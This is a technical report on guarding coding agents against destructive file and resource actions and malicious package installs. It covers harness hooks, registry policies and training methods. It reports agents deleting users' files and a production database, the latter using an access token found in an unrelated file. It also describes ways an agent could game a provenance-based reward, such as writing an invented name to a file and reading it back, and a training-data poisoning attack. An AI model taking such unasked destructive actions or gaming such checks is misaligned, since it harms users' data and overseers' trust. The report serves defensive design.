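Some coding tools block edits to any file that the agent has not read in the session. Reading the file proves that the path exists and lets the agent see whether it is the right file. Many editing tools also require the agent to quote the text it wants to replace, so an edit to the wrong file usually fails because the text isn't there. These rules cover only the editing tool, so the agent can still overwrite an unread file with a shell command unless the harness checks those too.

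A July 2025 incident shows why moving files needs a separate check. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was using Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a directory failed, the agent continued as if the directory existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. This account comes from Gupta's bug report and a session log that the database calls "purported". In Gupta's forum thread, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a commenter quotes the agent's explanation that the command "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to an unknown location. That explanation was a guess made afterwards, and it differs from the database's account of overwritten files.

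### A move to a folder that was never created

In one example of such a loss, a user on a Linux machine has three files, `jan.csv`, `feb.csv` and `mar.csv`, and asks an agent to move them into a new folder called "old reports".

| Command | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir old reports` | One new folder | Two new folders, `old` and `reports`, because the name has no quotation marks |
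| `mv jan.csv "old reports"` | The file moves into the folder | The folder doesn't exist, so the file gets the new name `old reports` |
| `mv feb.csv "old reports"` | The file moves into the folder | The February file replaces the January file |
| `mv mar.csv "old reports"` | The file moves into the folder | The March file replaces the February file |

Only the March data survive, in a file called `old reports`. A harness should stop when an earlier command returns an error, but that would not prevent the loss here, because all four commands return an exit code of zero, which means success on Linux. A provenance record would not help either, because the folder's name came from the user.

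The harness catches the mistake if it checks, before the first `mv`, whether `old reports` is an existing folder. It isn't, so the harness blocks the command, leaving all three files in place, and shows the agent a listing of the current directory. The listing contains `old` and `reports`, which makes the mistake obvious.

Safer commands would also have helped. A single `mv` command for all three files would have failed, because the destination for several files must be an existing folder. A slash after the folder's name also makes `mv` fail for a single file if the folder doesn't exist. The `-n` option stops `mv` from replacing an existing file.

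### Paths that lead somewhere else

Even a correct listing can mislead an agent if the shell or file system interprets the path differently. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code created a folder named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, which holds most of a person's files, so the command deleted that directory instead. In December, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's analysis of another loss, in which a delete command listed three project folders followed by `~/`.

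OpenAI found a related error in GPT-5.6. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who investigated a handful of reports of deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had usually given the agent full access without a sandbox.

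Links between folders can have the same effect. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Cross writes that the developer had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows directory junction, a kind of link, led outside it (*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, 2026). This case is less certain than the others because the developer has since deleted the original post (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

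The harness should therefore check where a path leads, not just how the agent wrote it. Before a deletion, it should expand `~` and variables, follow links and junctions, and work out the absolute path. It should stop if that path is the home directory or lies outside the agent's working folder. If the target is a folder, the harness has to resolve and check any links inside it too. It should then pass the resolved path to the delete command, so that the shell cannot interpret the original text differently.

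A system can add protection without asking the user more questions. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested YoloFS, a file system designed for coding agents, on 112 routine tasks. YoloFS required fewer user interactions than the baseline and had the same success rate.

### When a guessed resource ID is real

A resource ID identifies one item in a database, code repository or cloud account. The chance that a guessed ID matches an existing item depends on the ID's format.

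| Format | Possible values | Chance that a random guess is real |
|---|---|---|
| Random ID with 122 random bits, a common type in cloud services | About 5 × 10³⁶ | Practically zero |
| First seven characters of a commit hash, in a repository with 100,000 commits | About 268 million | About 1 in 2,700 |
| Order number, where the orders run from 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | Almost certain within that range |
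| Readable name, such as `staging-db` | No fixed number | High if the team follows common naming habits |

A model doesn't guess at random, so it may do better than these odds for short or patterned IDs. An existence check will stop nearly every invented ID when IDs are long and random, but it is almost useless for order numbers and readable names, where the harness has to check what the ID refers to.

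There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an agent destroying something by using an ID it had invented. In the documented losses, the agent acted on something real but misjudged what it was or how much the action would affect. In July 2026, for example, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database, which real customers use, for the test database. Backups restored only part of the data.

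The fullest record concerns PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found two sets of credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a delete command with the volume's ID, but the volume held the production database.

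Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs on access tokens. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab writes that limited tokens existed but the token creation process did not make the choice clear.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Neither account says where the agent got the ID, but the ID appears to be long and random, so the agent almost certainly read it somewhere.

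In that case, a provenance record would have tagged the ID as retrieved, and an existence check would have passed it. An identity check could have stopped the deletion. Before running the command, the harness would query Railway for the project, environments and services that use the volume. The results would include production, while the agent's task concerned staging, so the harness would block the command and show the user the volume's name and the services that depend on it. The harness could also block the command simply because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

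A delay before permanent deletion protects against mistakes that such a check misses. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted them immediately. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup because the newer ones had apparently been deleted with the volume. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. The law professor William Baude also recovered deleted files in November 2026, according to Cross. Claude had deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a page-renumbering task, and Baude restored them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

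## Where to enforce the check

A check prevents harm only if it runs before the action and the agent can't skip it. A gate is a rule that blocks an action until its identifier has passed a check. A developer can ask for checks in the prompt, rely on the model to check without being asked, build a rule into the harness, or leave checking to the registry or platform.

| Place | What it sees | What it costs | How it fails |
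|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Everything the model reads | Almost nothing | Covers only the problems it names, and the model may not follow it |
| The model's own habit | Everything the model reads | A search or lookup, when the model chooses to make one | Varies with the model, the harness and the wording of the request |
| Rule in the harness | The exact command, the user's messages and the record of origins | Development, a lookup for each name, and some false blocks | Misses installs that take a route the rule doesn't cover |
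| Registry or platform | Every upload and publisher, for all users | Work for administrators, and refused names for honest publishers | Doesn't know what the user asked for, and often acts after the first downloads |

Only the last two are gates in the strict sense, because a model can ignore an instruction or skip a habit.

### Twelve traps in setup instructions

Bagmar and Saraf made the most direct comparison of these options in mid-2026, when they tested whether coding agents notice bad setup instructions. They wrote Python projects with twelve kinds of trap and gave them to nine pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with three Claude models, GitHub's Copilot CLI with two of those models, OpenAI's Codex CLI with three GPT models, and Cursor, which chose a model itself. The prompt, which did not mention security, asked the agent to read the project files, install the dependencies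 and check that the main module loaded.

Each trap broke one of three properties that a secure install needs. The package must come from a trusted source (authentic), have the name the developer meant (intended), and be a version with no known unpatched vulnerability (safe). A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing the package.

The table gives totals across all nine pairings. The untrusted registry has two rows because the researchers tested it at two kinds of address.

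| Property | Trap | Runs caught | Pairings that caught at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 9 |
| Intended | Real name with a changed hyphen or dot | 217 of 270 | 5 |
| Intended | Misspelling in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 | 9 |
| Intended | Misspelling with a harmless-sounding explanation | 234 of 270 | 6 |
| Intended | Two project files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 | 9 |
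| Intended | 377 misspelt names in one file | 44 of 90 | 3 |
| Intended | Error message that recommends a wrong package | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| Authentic | Internal registry that also offers a fake `pytest` | 55 of 90 | 5 |
| Authentic | Untrusted registry on the local machine | 17 of 90 | 1 |
| Authentic | Untrusted registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Authentic | Extra registry hidden in `requirements.txt` | 25 of 90 | 1 |
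| Authentic | Build file that switches pip to hostile settings | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Safe | Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 |

The agents caught most bad package names but missed most bad package sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that training data contains many warnings about misspelt packages, while adding a second registry looks routine because many companies have good reason to do it. A second registry allows dependency confusion, as in the test with a fake `pytest`, where the internal registry offered version 99.0.0.

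The good results for names don't carry over to names the model invents. These traps put wrong names in documents the agent reads, and a model can catch a misspelling by remembering the real name. It has no such memory for a name it invented. In one control test, the project imported the library Celery but its documents named no package. All seven models supplied the right name every time, but this was an easy case because Celery is well known.

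No pairing of model and coding tool refused to install a vulnerable version. Claude Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The others never mentioned it, although the models could describe the same vulnerabilities when asked directly.

Smaller tests on npm and in Rust gave similar results for bad sources. Of three models, only Opus 4.8 refused an untrusted registry before installing, and only in the npm test with a public web address.

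### The same model in two harnesses

Two of the traps gave opposite results when the researchers kept the model and the project the same and changed only the harness.

| Model and trap | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, registry on the local machine | Caught 10 of 10 | Caught 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry at a public web address | Caught 0 of 10 | Caught 10 of 10 |

Neither harness was safer overall, but both differences are far too large to be due to chance. A team therefore can't judge an agent's safety from tests of its model in another harness.

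The reasons for the differences are less certain. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for approval before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on its uncertainty. But they ran every test without a person present to approve commands, and the harnesses also have different system prompts. They attribute the second result to Copilot CLI's prompt, which makes its models cautious about unfamiliar domains.

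The local registry is also a debatable test. Developers often run a copy of a registry on their own machines, so the researchers left this trap out of their prompt experiments. In the runs where Opus refused, it had better evidence than the address. It had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that looked for passwords and keys to send elsewhere.

### What an instruction in the prompt can do

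Bagmar and Saraf tried three security instructions on the Codex models, with 15 runs for each.

| Instruction added to the request | Hidden registry caught | Vulnerable version caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Be careful about security | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Verify package names and sources | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

None of these instructions mentions versions, and none helped with them. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check every pinned version for known vulnerabilities, it refused one vulnerable package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The models therefore needed a reminder about the specific risk.

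A longer prompt could list names, sources and versions together, though the study didn't test one. It would still cover only the risks its author had thought of. The model also reads the project's files alongside the prompt, so an attacker who can edit those files can use them to argue against the instruction. The best result in the table came from a prompt that described the trap used in the test, so a team would probably see a lower result against an attack it had not foreseen.

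### What models do by habit

Some habits are reliable. For example, all nine pairings refused to install the package recommended in an error message, because the project's own files did not list it.

Looking identifiers up is less reliable. Spira and colleagues asked six models in Cursor CLI to clone ten recent repositories, giving only each repository's name. Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web in 73% of runs and never gave a wrong address in its 155 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs and was wrong 71.5% of the time on average. The other four models searched in 59 to 99% of runs and were wrong in 1.5 to 8%. A team that switched from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 would have lost most of its protection against wrong addresses, even if it changed nothing else.

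Models can also fail to check a package even when they are able to. In one test by Bagmar and Saraf, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it found the problem all ten times, but the package's code had already run.

The paper also includes a conversation in which Opus 4.8 installed `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular package `tqdm`, at the user's request. When asked whether it had verified the package, the model listed steps it had skipped, such as looking at the PyPI page and asking whether the user meant `tqdm`. The package turned out to be harmless. This is only one conversation, but it is consistent with the ten reviews and suggests that a harness should prompt the model for the review before the install.

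Warnings from the package manager don't solve the problem either. npm reports known vulnerabilities after it installs a package. In 20 such installs, Opus 4.8 passed the warning on to the user every time and GPT-5.5 did so once.

### A hook in the harness

A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, in this case just before a shell command. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It ignores commands that don't install packages with pip. For the rest, it makes seven checks:

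- whether the name is one edit, a swapped pair of letters or a changed separator away from a popular package's name
- whether PyPI has the package
- whether its first release is less than 30 days old
- whether the command uses an untrusted registry
- whether a requirements file contains a hidden registry or a pinned version that needs checking
- whether the command switches pip to another settings file
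- whether a pinned version has a known vulnerability that a later release fixes

If any check fails, the hook blocks the command and tells the agent why. It never rewrites the command itself.

The version below adds a test of where the name came from and rules for when a lookup fails.

```
before the harness runs a command:
    packages = everything the command would install,
               including the contents of requirements files
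    sources  = registries named in the command, in those files
               or in pip's settings

    if it installs packages but the list is unreadable:   BLOCK
    if a source's full host name is not on the safe list: BLOCK

    for each package the team has not already approved:
        answer = ask the registry, up to three times
        if the registry does not reply:
            answer = a saved answer less than 24 hours old
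            if there is none: BLOCK, "not checked, try later"

        if the answer is "no such package":               BLOCK
        if the name is one edit from a popular package:   BLOCK
        if the first release is under 30 days old:        BLOCK
        if the version has a known flaw with a fix:       BLOCK
        if the name came from the model's memory or from
           program output, and the project's official
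           documentation does not give it:                ASK USER
    ALLOW

if the hook crashes or runs out of time:                  BLOCK
```

The hook has to distinguish a "no such package" reply from no reply at all. A "no such package" reply is evidence that the name is wrong, so the agent should look for another. A missing reply is not evidence about the name, and an agent that confuses the two may drop a correct package and invent a replacement.

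Blocking installs when the registry is down causes little extra disruption, because pip usually can't download the package then either. PyPI's *Common questions* says that the registry's availability isn't guaranteed, and advises anyone who needs a guarantee to run a mirror (a copy of the registry) or a private index. If a team does this, the hook and pip should use the same one, or the hook may approve one package while pip installs another. If only the vulnerability database is down, the harness could allow the install and retry that check before the software goes live, because a vulnerable version usually does no harm until the program uses the faulty code.

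The check needs to match registries against the safe list exactly. The published pseudocode for the original hook accepts any registry whose address contains a trusted name, so an attacker could pass the check by putting a trusted name inside a longer address.

#### How well the hook worked

The original hook caught ten of the eleven traps the researchers tested it on, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the package that the error message recommended, because that package exists on PyPI and looks ordinary. Every agent caught that package, so the hook and a model together covered all eleven traps. The origin test in the pseudocode is meant to let the hook catch the package too.

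The researchers built the hook to catch these traps, so the result shows that the design can work but doesn't measure how often it would stop a new attack. The hook also has no identity check. In the PDF example, `tabula` would probably pass, because it has been on PyPI for years and its name is more than one edit from `tabula-py`. The comparison with official documentation is meant to catch such cases.

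To estimate false alarms, Bagmar and Saraf ran the name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. The hook flagged five (0.5%), all real packages with names one edit away from another popular name, such as `tomli` and `toml`. That is half the false-block rate in this report's worked example. At that rate, a project with 30 direct dependencies would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, though the team would need to approve each flagged package only once. The rate could be higher for less popular packages, which the researchers didn't test. A company with its own registry would also get constant alarms until it added that registry to the safe list.

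#### Installs the hook can't see

The hook reads pip commands, but an agent can install packages in other ways. For example, `uv sync` names no packages and installs whatever a project file lists. Bagmar and Saraf recommend checking the final list of packages the package manager is about to install, whatever command produced it.

A private index that serves only approved packages would cover more of the ways an agent can install a package, including scripts that assemble a name while they run. The sandbox would have to block direct connections to PyPI, or the agent could bypass the index. The drawback is that somebody has to approve each new package.

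The harness can gate other identifiers in the same way. For example, a fetch tool could open only known addresses, and a clone tool could run only after a search.

### What the registries do now

A registry can protect all its users at once, including those who have never heard of slopsquatting. PyPI, for example, rejects a new project if its name matches a module in Python's standard library, is confusingly similar to an existing project's name, has been prohibited by administrators, or has already been registered by someone who hasn't published anything under it, according to its FAQ. One prohibited name is `requirements.txt`, because people often type `pip install requirements.txt` and forget the `-r` that tells pip to read the file.

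The prohibited list would suit names that models repeatedly invent, and it already includes some of the 88 that all five of Churilov's models produced. Adding the rest would take little work. PyPI also releases a project's name when the owner deletes the project, so an attacker can take over a name that was genuine when a model was trained. The harness can't assume that a name the model reproduces correctly still belongs to the same people.

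Since 2025, PyPI has also automatically flagged possible typosquats when someone creates a project (PyPI, 2025). Its administrators handled more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. They can quarantine a project, which stops anyone from installing it while they investigate.

These times start when somebody sends a report, but the damage may happen earlier. PyPI (2026) describes an attack in which malicious versions of `litellm`, a popular package, stayed available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which people and machines downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first after 1 hour and 19 minutes. The first report of a malicious package with an invented name might take much longer. PyPI's workload is also growing, as it now gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, about twice the average for 2025.

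#### Attempts to reserve names from outside

In June and July 2025, more than 250 new accounts published 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. Many of the project names may have been commands from popular packages, mistaken for package names as `huggingface-cli` was. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), administrators learned of the projects from a user to whom Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a nonexistent package. The administrators removed the projects and blocked the accounts' email domain.

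The accounts turned out to belong to the security team of the company that owns the domain. The team had been registering names to keep attackers from using them against the company's systems, but to PyPI this had looked like preparation for an attack. The company apologised and stopped registering the names, and PyPI lifted the block (PyPI, *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up*, 2025).

Volunteers who registered likely names for packages that connect agents to other software met similar objections on the Python forum, in a thread called *Slopsquatting for the common good*. One reply said that mass registration breaks PyPI's rules and advised the volunteers to ask the administrators to prohibit the names. Another pointed out that honest developers who wanted one of those names would now have to ask the volunteers for it.

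#### npm and GitHub

npm says on its page *Threats and Mitigations*, last edited in July 2024, that it can detect typosquats and block their publication. It also scans packages for malicious content. It says that it can't detect dependency confusion, and the page does not mention invented names.

The larger change came in July 2026 with version 12 of the npm program. By default, it no longer runs install scripts from dependencies or fetches dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The block also covers packages that npm would have compiled automatically (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026).

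Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the nearly 800 malicious packages of August 2026, which did not need them. An agent that can edit a project's settings can also allow the scripts again, so the harness should require a person to approve that change.

Default waiting periods for new releases differ. npm's minimum release age is off unless the user sets it, while pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, according to the blogger Robert. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default, except for security fixes.

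Repository platforms have done less. Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub could forbid a new repository from using the name of an existing one under a different owner. That would stop most of the attacks they describe, but it would also prevent developers from copying a project to their own account under the same name, which they routinely do. They also suggest that GitHub could register likely wrong names itself and redirect them to the right project, without affecting existing users.

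### Who says the duty is whose

Spira and colleagues reported their findings on repositories and skills to the companies involved and published the replies, which arrived between February and May 2026.

| Company or project | Reply |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Not a security risk in GitHub, where creating repositories under free names is expected. The risk comes from models and agents |
| Cline | Will consider warnings or other safeguards |
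| Cursor | Not eligible for a reward, because the programme excludes requests to run untrusted instructions |
| Google | Filed a bug, and the product team will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | Out of scope, because the programme excludes the content of model responses |
| OpenClaw | Out of scope, because a trusted user installed the skill |
| Anthropic | Out of scope, because the programme excludes invented content and the agents belong to other companies |
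| xAI | Out of scope for the security programme. Its safety team sent a general acknowledgement |
| ClawHub | Agrees that there is a supply-chain risk and is considering several changes |
| NanoClaw | Expected behaviour, because the damage stays inside the agent's container |
| ZeroClaw | No reply by the time of the paper |

Many of these replies came from programmes that pay for security reports, and their rules determine which reports earn a reward, so "out of scope" doesn't mean that a company will never fix the problem. Anthropic, for instance, referred the researchers to a separate address for model behaviour, though they had received no answer when they wrote the paper.

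Cursor compared the case to a user asking for an untrusted repository, and OpenClaw compared it to a user choosing to install a bad skill. Neither comparison fits the experiments, in which the user asked for a genuine project and the agent picked the wrong one. NanoClaw's answer is stronger because a container does protect the rest of the machine, but the attacker can still take whatever data the agent has inside it.

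ClawHub, which gave the most specific answer, is considering reserving risky names, checking new skills for names close to existing ones, and making assistants look up a skill's details before they install it. It also argued that registering a wrong name isn't enough for an attack, because its scans would block a malicious skill. The experiments can't show whether the scans would do so, because the researchers published only harmless copies, but they cite another study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

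Package registries leave the check to users. After the 2025 incident, PyPI reminded users to verify every project name, including names suggested by an AI model. An older npm article, *AppSec POV on dependency management*, tells developers that they are responsible for choosing dependencies carefully. This advice is reasonable for someone who types the install command, but a person who asks an agent for "a library that reads tables from PDFs" may never see the name before the package runs. In practice, then, whoever sets up the harness is responsible for the check.

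## Training agents to check

Training can make a model invent fewer names, and it can separately teach an agent to look names up before acting on them. A model that recalls names more accurately may still never look one up, so nothing catches its remaining errors. Its memory also can't include a name that an attacker registered last week. In tests by Spira and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 remembered the owners of recent repositories poorly, but its habit of searching made up for that.

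### Restricting the names a model can write

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that prevents a model from writing a package name that isn't on a list. It changes how the system picks each token but not the model itself, so it needs no training.

1. Before the model runs, the software compiles the list into an automaton, a structure that shows which characters can follow any given beginning. The researchers used 706,618 names from PyPI.
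2. While the model writes, a parser tracks whether the text is prose, ordinary code or an install command. It does nothing until `pip install` appears in a code block.
3. From then on, the software works out which tokens would keep the name on course to match at least one name on the list. A token often contains several characters, so it tests them one by one.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the model chooses from what is left.
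5. The model can end the name only when it has written a complete name from the list. If the command installs several packages, the software repeats the process for each.

The researchers tested five open models with about seven or eight billion parameters. PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.25 and 8.39% to zero, as its design guarantees, but answers took 7 to 28% longer. Putting real package names in the prompt instead left 3.3 to 5.9% invented. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, did not change, but the solutions are functions, not install commands, so PackMonitor would have had little opportunity to affect them.

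A name on the list can still be wrong or hostile. In the PDF example, PackMonitor would allow both `camelot` and `tabula`. PackMonitor could also turn a harmless error into a harmful one. If a model invented a package name beginning with "pdf", pip would normally report that no such package exists. With PackMonitor, the model would have to finish the name as a real package that begins the same way, whatever that package does. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the packages suited the request.

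The protection against attackers also depends on the list. The researchers recommend refreshing it regularly, but each refresh adds any invented names that attackers have registered since the last one. PackMonitor also lets a team supply a list of packages it has approved instead.

So far, the researchers have tested it only on chat answers that contain `pip install`, not on requirements files or agents carrying out tasks. It also requires control over how the model picks tokens, which a team has when it runs the model on its own machines but usually not when it uses a commercial service.

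### Unlearning invented names

Another approach is to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The 2024 baseline study fine-tuned two models on answers without invented names. In one of them, DeepSeek-Coder, the share of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7%, according to Liu and colleagues.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid that loss with a method they call adaptive unlearning. The model answers a coding question and lists the packages its answer needs. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index and sorts the tokens into valid names, invented names and everything else. Training then reduces the total

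L = 1.00·L(valid) + 1.25·L(invented) + 1.00·L(other)

The first term falls as the model assigns higher probability to real names, and the second falls as it assigns lower probability to invented ones. The third keeps the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. In an early version without the third term, the model's coding ability fell sharply.

The model trains on each batch of answers several times before it writes new ones. Once a question no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle continues. Rewording is meant to stop the model from learning only how to answer particular wordings.

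| Model | Invented packages before | Invented packages after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.23% | 2.56% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Both halves of the method mattered for the smaller model. Reinforcing valid names alone left 12.06% invented, and suppressing invented names alone left 12.42%.

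The test was narrow, however. The researchers trained on 20 questions chosen because they provoked many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same questions. The results show that the improvement survives rewording, but not that it extends to new tasks. The method was also less precise than the researchers suggest. In the smaller model, answers to general instructions shifted about 70% as much as answers about packages, although ordinary code changed little.

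#### How an attacker can corrupt the training

Adaptive unlearning treats every name in the PyPI index as valid. If an attacker registers an invented name before the researchers save their copy of the index, the software labels the name valid, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and note that nothing in the training process would reveal it. They advise auditing the copy for such packages before using it.

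Churilov concludes from the registration data that the necessary conditions occur but are rare. The risk is greater if attackers choose the names that models invent most often, because those names would come up most often in training. An old copy of the index isn't necessarily safer, since it may still list malicious packages that the registries have removed.

Training can also reinforce the wrong name when no attacker is involved. In a web framework example from *LLM Ghostbusters*, training raised the probability of `wsgiref` from near zero to near certainty. `wsgiref` is part of Python's standard library, so it needs no installation. It counted as a valid package only because PyPI also has a project with that name. A team that uses this method should train on names that have passed an identity check, not on everything in the registry.

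### A reward for looking names up

Developers can teach a habit through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model will learn to check identifiers only if an attempt that checks them scores higher than one that guesses correctly without checking.

There seems to be no published test of a reward that uses the origin of each identifier, so the following design is a proposal. The score for one attempt, or episode, is

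R = S − a·W − b·U − c·N

- S is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not.
- W is the number of actions the agent took on a wrong identifier. Whoever designs the task has to supply the acceptable answers.
- U is the number of self-generated identifiers the agent acted on without checking them. The harness finds these by comparing the provenance record with the log of tool calls.
- N is the number of needless checks, such as looking up a package from a lock file or repeating a lookup.

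The table uses a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.05. These weights are only for illustration.

| Episode | S | W | U | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for a PDF library, confirms `camelot-py` in the project's documentation and installs it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The agent installs `pdfplumber` from memory, and it works | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The agent installs `camelot` from memory, and the program fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.50 |
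| The agent looks up a package from the lock file three times, then installs it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.85 |

The lucky guess with `pdfplumber` is the most important case because a reward for success alone would score it the same as the careful search. Most names that agents produce from memory are right, so training with that reward would often reinforce guessing.

Two existing reward designs for tool use don't penalize an agent for guessing an identifier correctly instead of looking it up. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives half the weight to correct arguments, but an argument recalled from memory scores as much as one the agent looked up. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) rewards individual steps, but not in successful attempts, to avoid double-counting, so an agent that succeeds earns no extra reward for checking.

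#### Choosing the weights

The weights determine how sure an agent must be before it skips a check. Suppose there is a chance s that a name came from the model's memory and not from a source that needs no check. Skipping the check costs s·b on average, and making it costs (1 − s)·c. Checking therefore scores better when

s > c/(b + c)

With the weights above, the agent should check the name whenever s is more than about 9%, even before counting the risk that the name is wrong. A model may have an internal signal of where a name came from, and this reward would favor using that signal.

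If 4% of the names from memory are wrong, a guess scores an average of 0.96 × 0.50 − 0.04 × 1.50, or 0.42. That is less than the 1.00 for a successful lookup but more than the 0 for giving up. If the agent cannot look the name up, these weights would teach it to guess when it should ask the user. To prevent this, b would have to be more than 0.92, or asking a sensible question would need its own reward.

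The weights should also reflect the possible harm. Deleting the wrong server should carry a far larger penalty than opening the wrong documentation page, so a and b could rise with L, the loss in the cost rule.

### What SAP's training achieved

Developers can also train a model on examples of good behaviour, without a reward. SAP, which labels the source of every argument in its example dialogues, works this way. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,000 of these dialogues.

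On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls, the model's average score rose from 22.1 to 30.4. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, it rose from 32.2 to 35.1. The source labels seem to explain most of the BFCL gain. When the researchers generated the same amount of data without the labels, the score reached only 24.0, and the largest loss was on tasks with long contexts. They found that this data contained no arguments their software could trace to an earlier tool result, so it gave the model few examples of reusing values from earlier results.

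SAP also trains the model to ask for missing information. The software takes a finished dialogue, replaces a value in the user's message with a vague reference, and makes a clarifying question the correct response. The user supplies the value in the next turn. On BFCL tasks with missing values, the score rose from 15.5 to 24.5. Without the rewritten dialogues it still reached 22.5, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training.

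These results come from one small model, trained in the same simulated environments that the benchmarks use, though with different requests and starting data. SAP teaches a model to copy values correctly and to ask for missing ones. Its source types don't cover recalled names, so it doesn't teach the model to look up a package name it remembers. Tian and colleagues suggest using the source labels to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, for instance for correctly reusing an earlier result, but they have not tried this.

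### How an agent could game the reward

An agent rewarded for checking names during reinforcement learning could score well in several ways without doing what the developers wanted.

*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), a proof of concept for agents that use Atlassian's workplace software, contains the published reward most similar to the one proposed here. In tasks that span several products, the agent earns 0.05 for reading existing data before it creates anything. It loses points for calling tools that don't exist, creating duplicates or making too many calls. But the 0.05 depends on the order of the calls, not on whether the agent uses what it reads. Under a similar rule for packages, an agent could look up `tabula`, read the description "Ascii table", install the package anyway and still earn the reward.

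The harness should count a lookup as a check only if the result supports the exact identifier the agent then uses. In some practice tasks, the lookup should reveal a problem, such as a missing package or the wrong publisher, so that the agent can score well only by changing its plan. If every lookup in training confirmed the agent's first choice, the agent could learn to make the call and ignore the result.

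If the reward relied on simple text matching, an agent could earn it by writing an invented name to a file and reading it back, which would make the name look retrieved. Training would then reinforce this trick. The training environment therefore needs the same rules as the live harness for tracing where names came from.

**Checking everything.** A model can learn to make unnecessary tool calls if its reward doesn't discourage them. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to use chemistry tools. When the reward measured only whether the model had called the tools it needed, the model learned to call everything, and its F1 score for choosing tools was 32.82. Adding a term that lowered the reward for unnecessary calls raised the score to 95.38. The model then made about 3.1 calls per question, almost exactly the number needed.

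A penalty can also be too strict. According to *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a flat penalty on extra calls punishes agents for gathering information they need. In a task that needs four calls, its reward applies no penalty until an agent makes more than six. In the proposed reward, N could likewise exclude the first one or two extra lookups.

### Scoring actions, not statements

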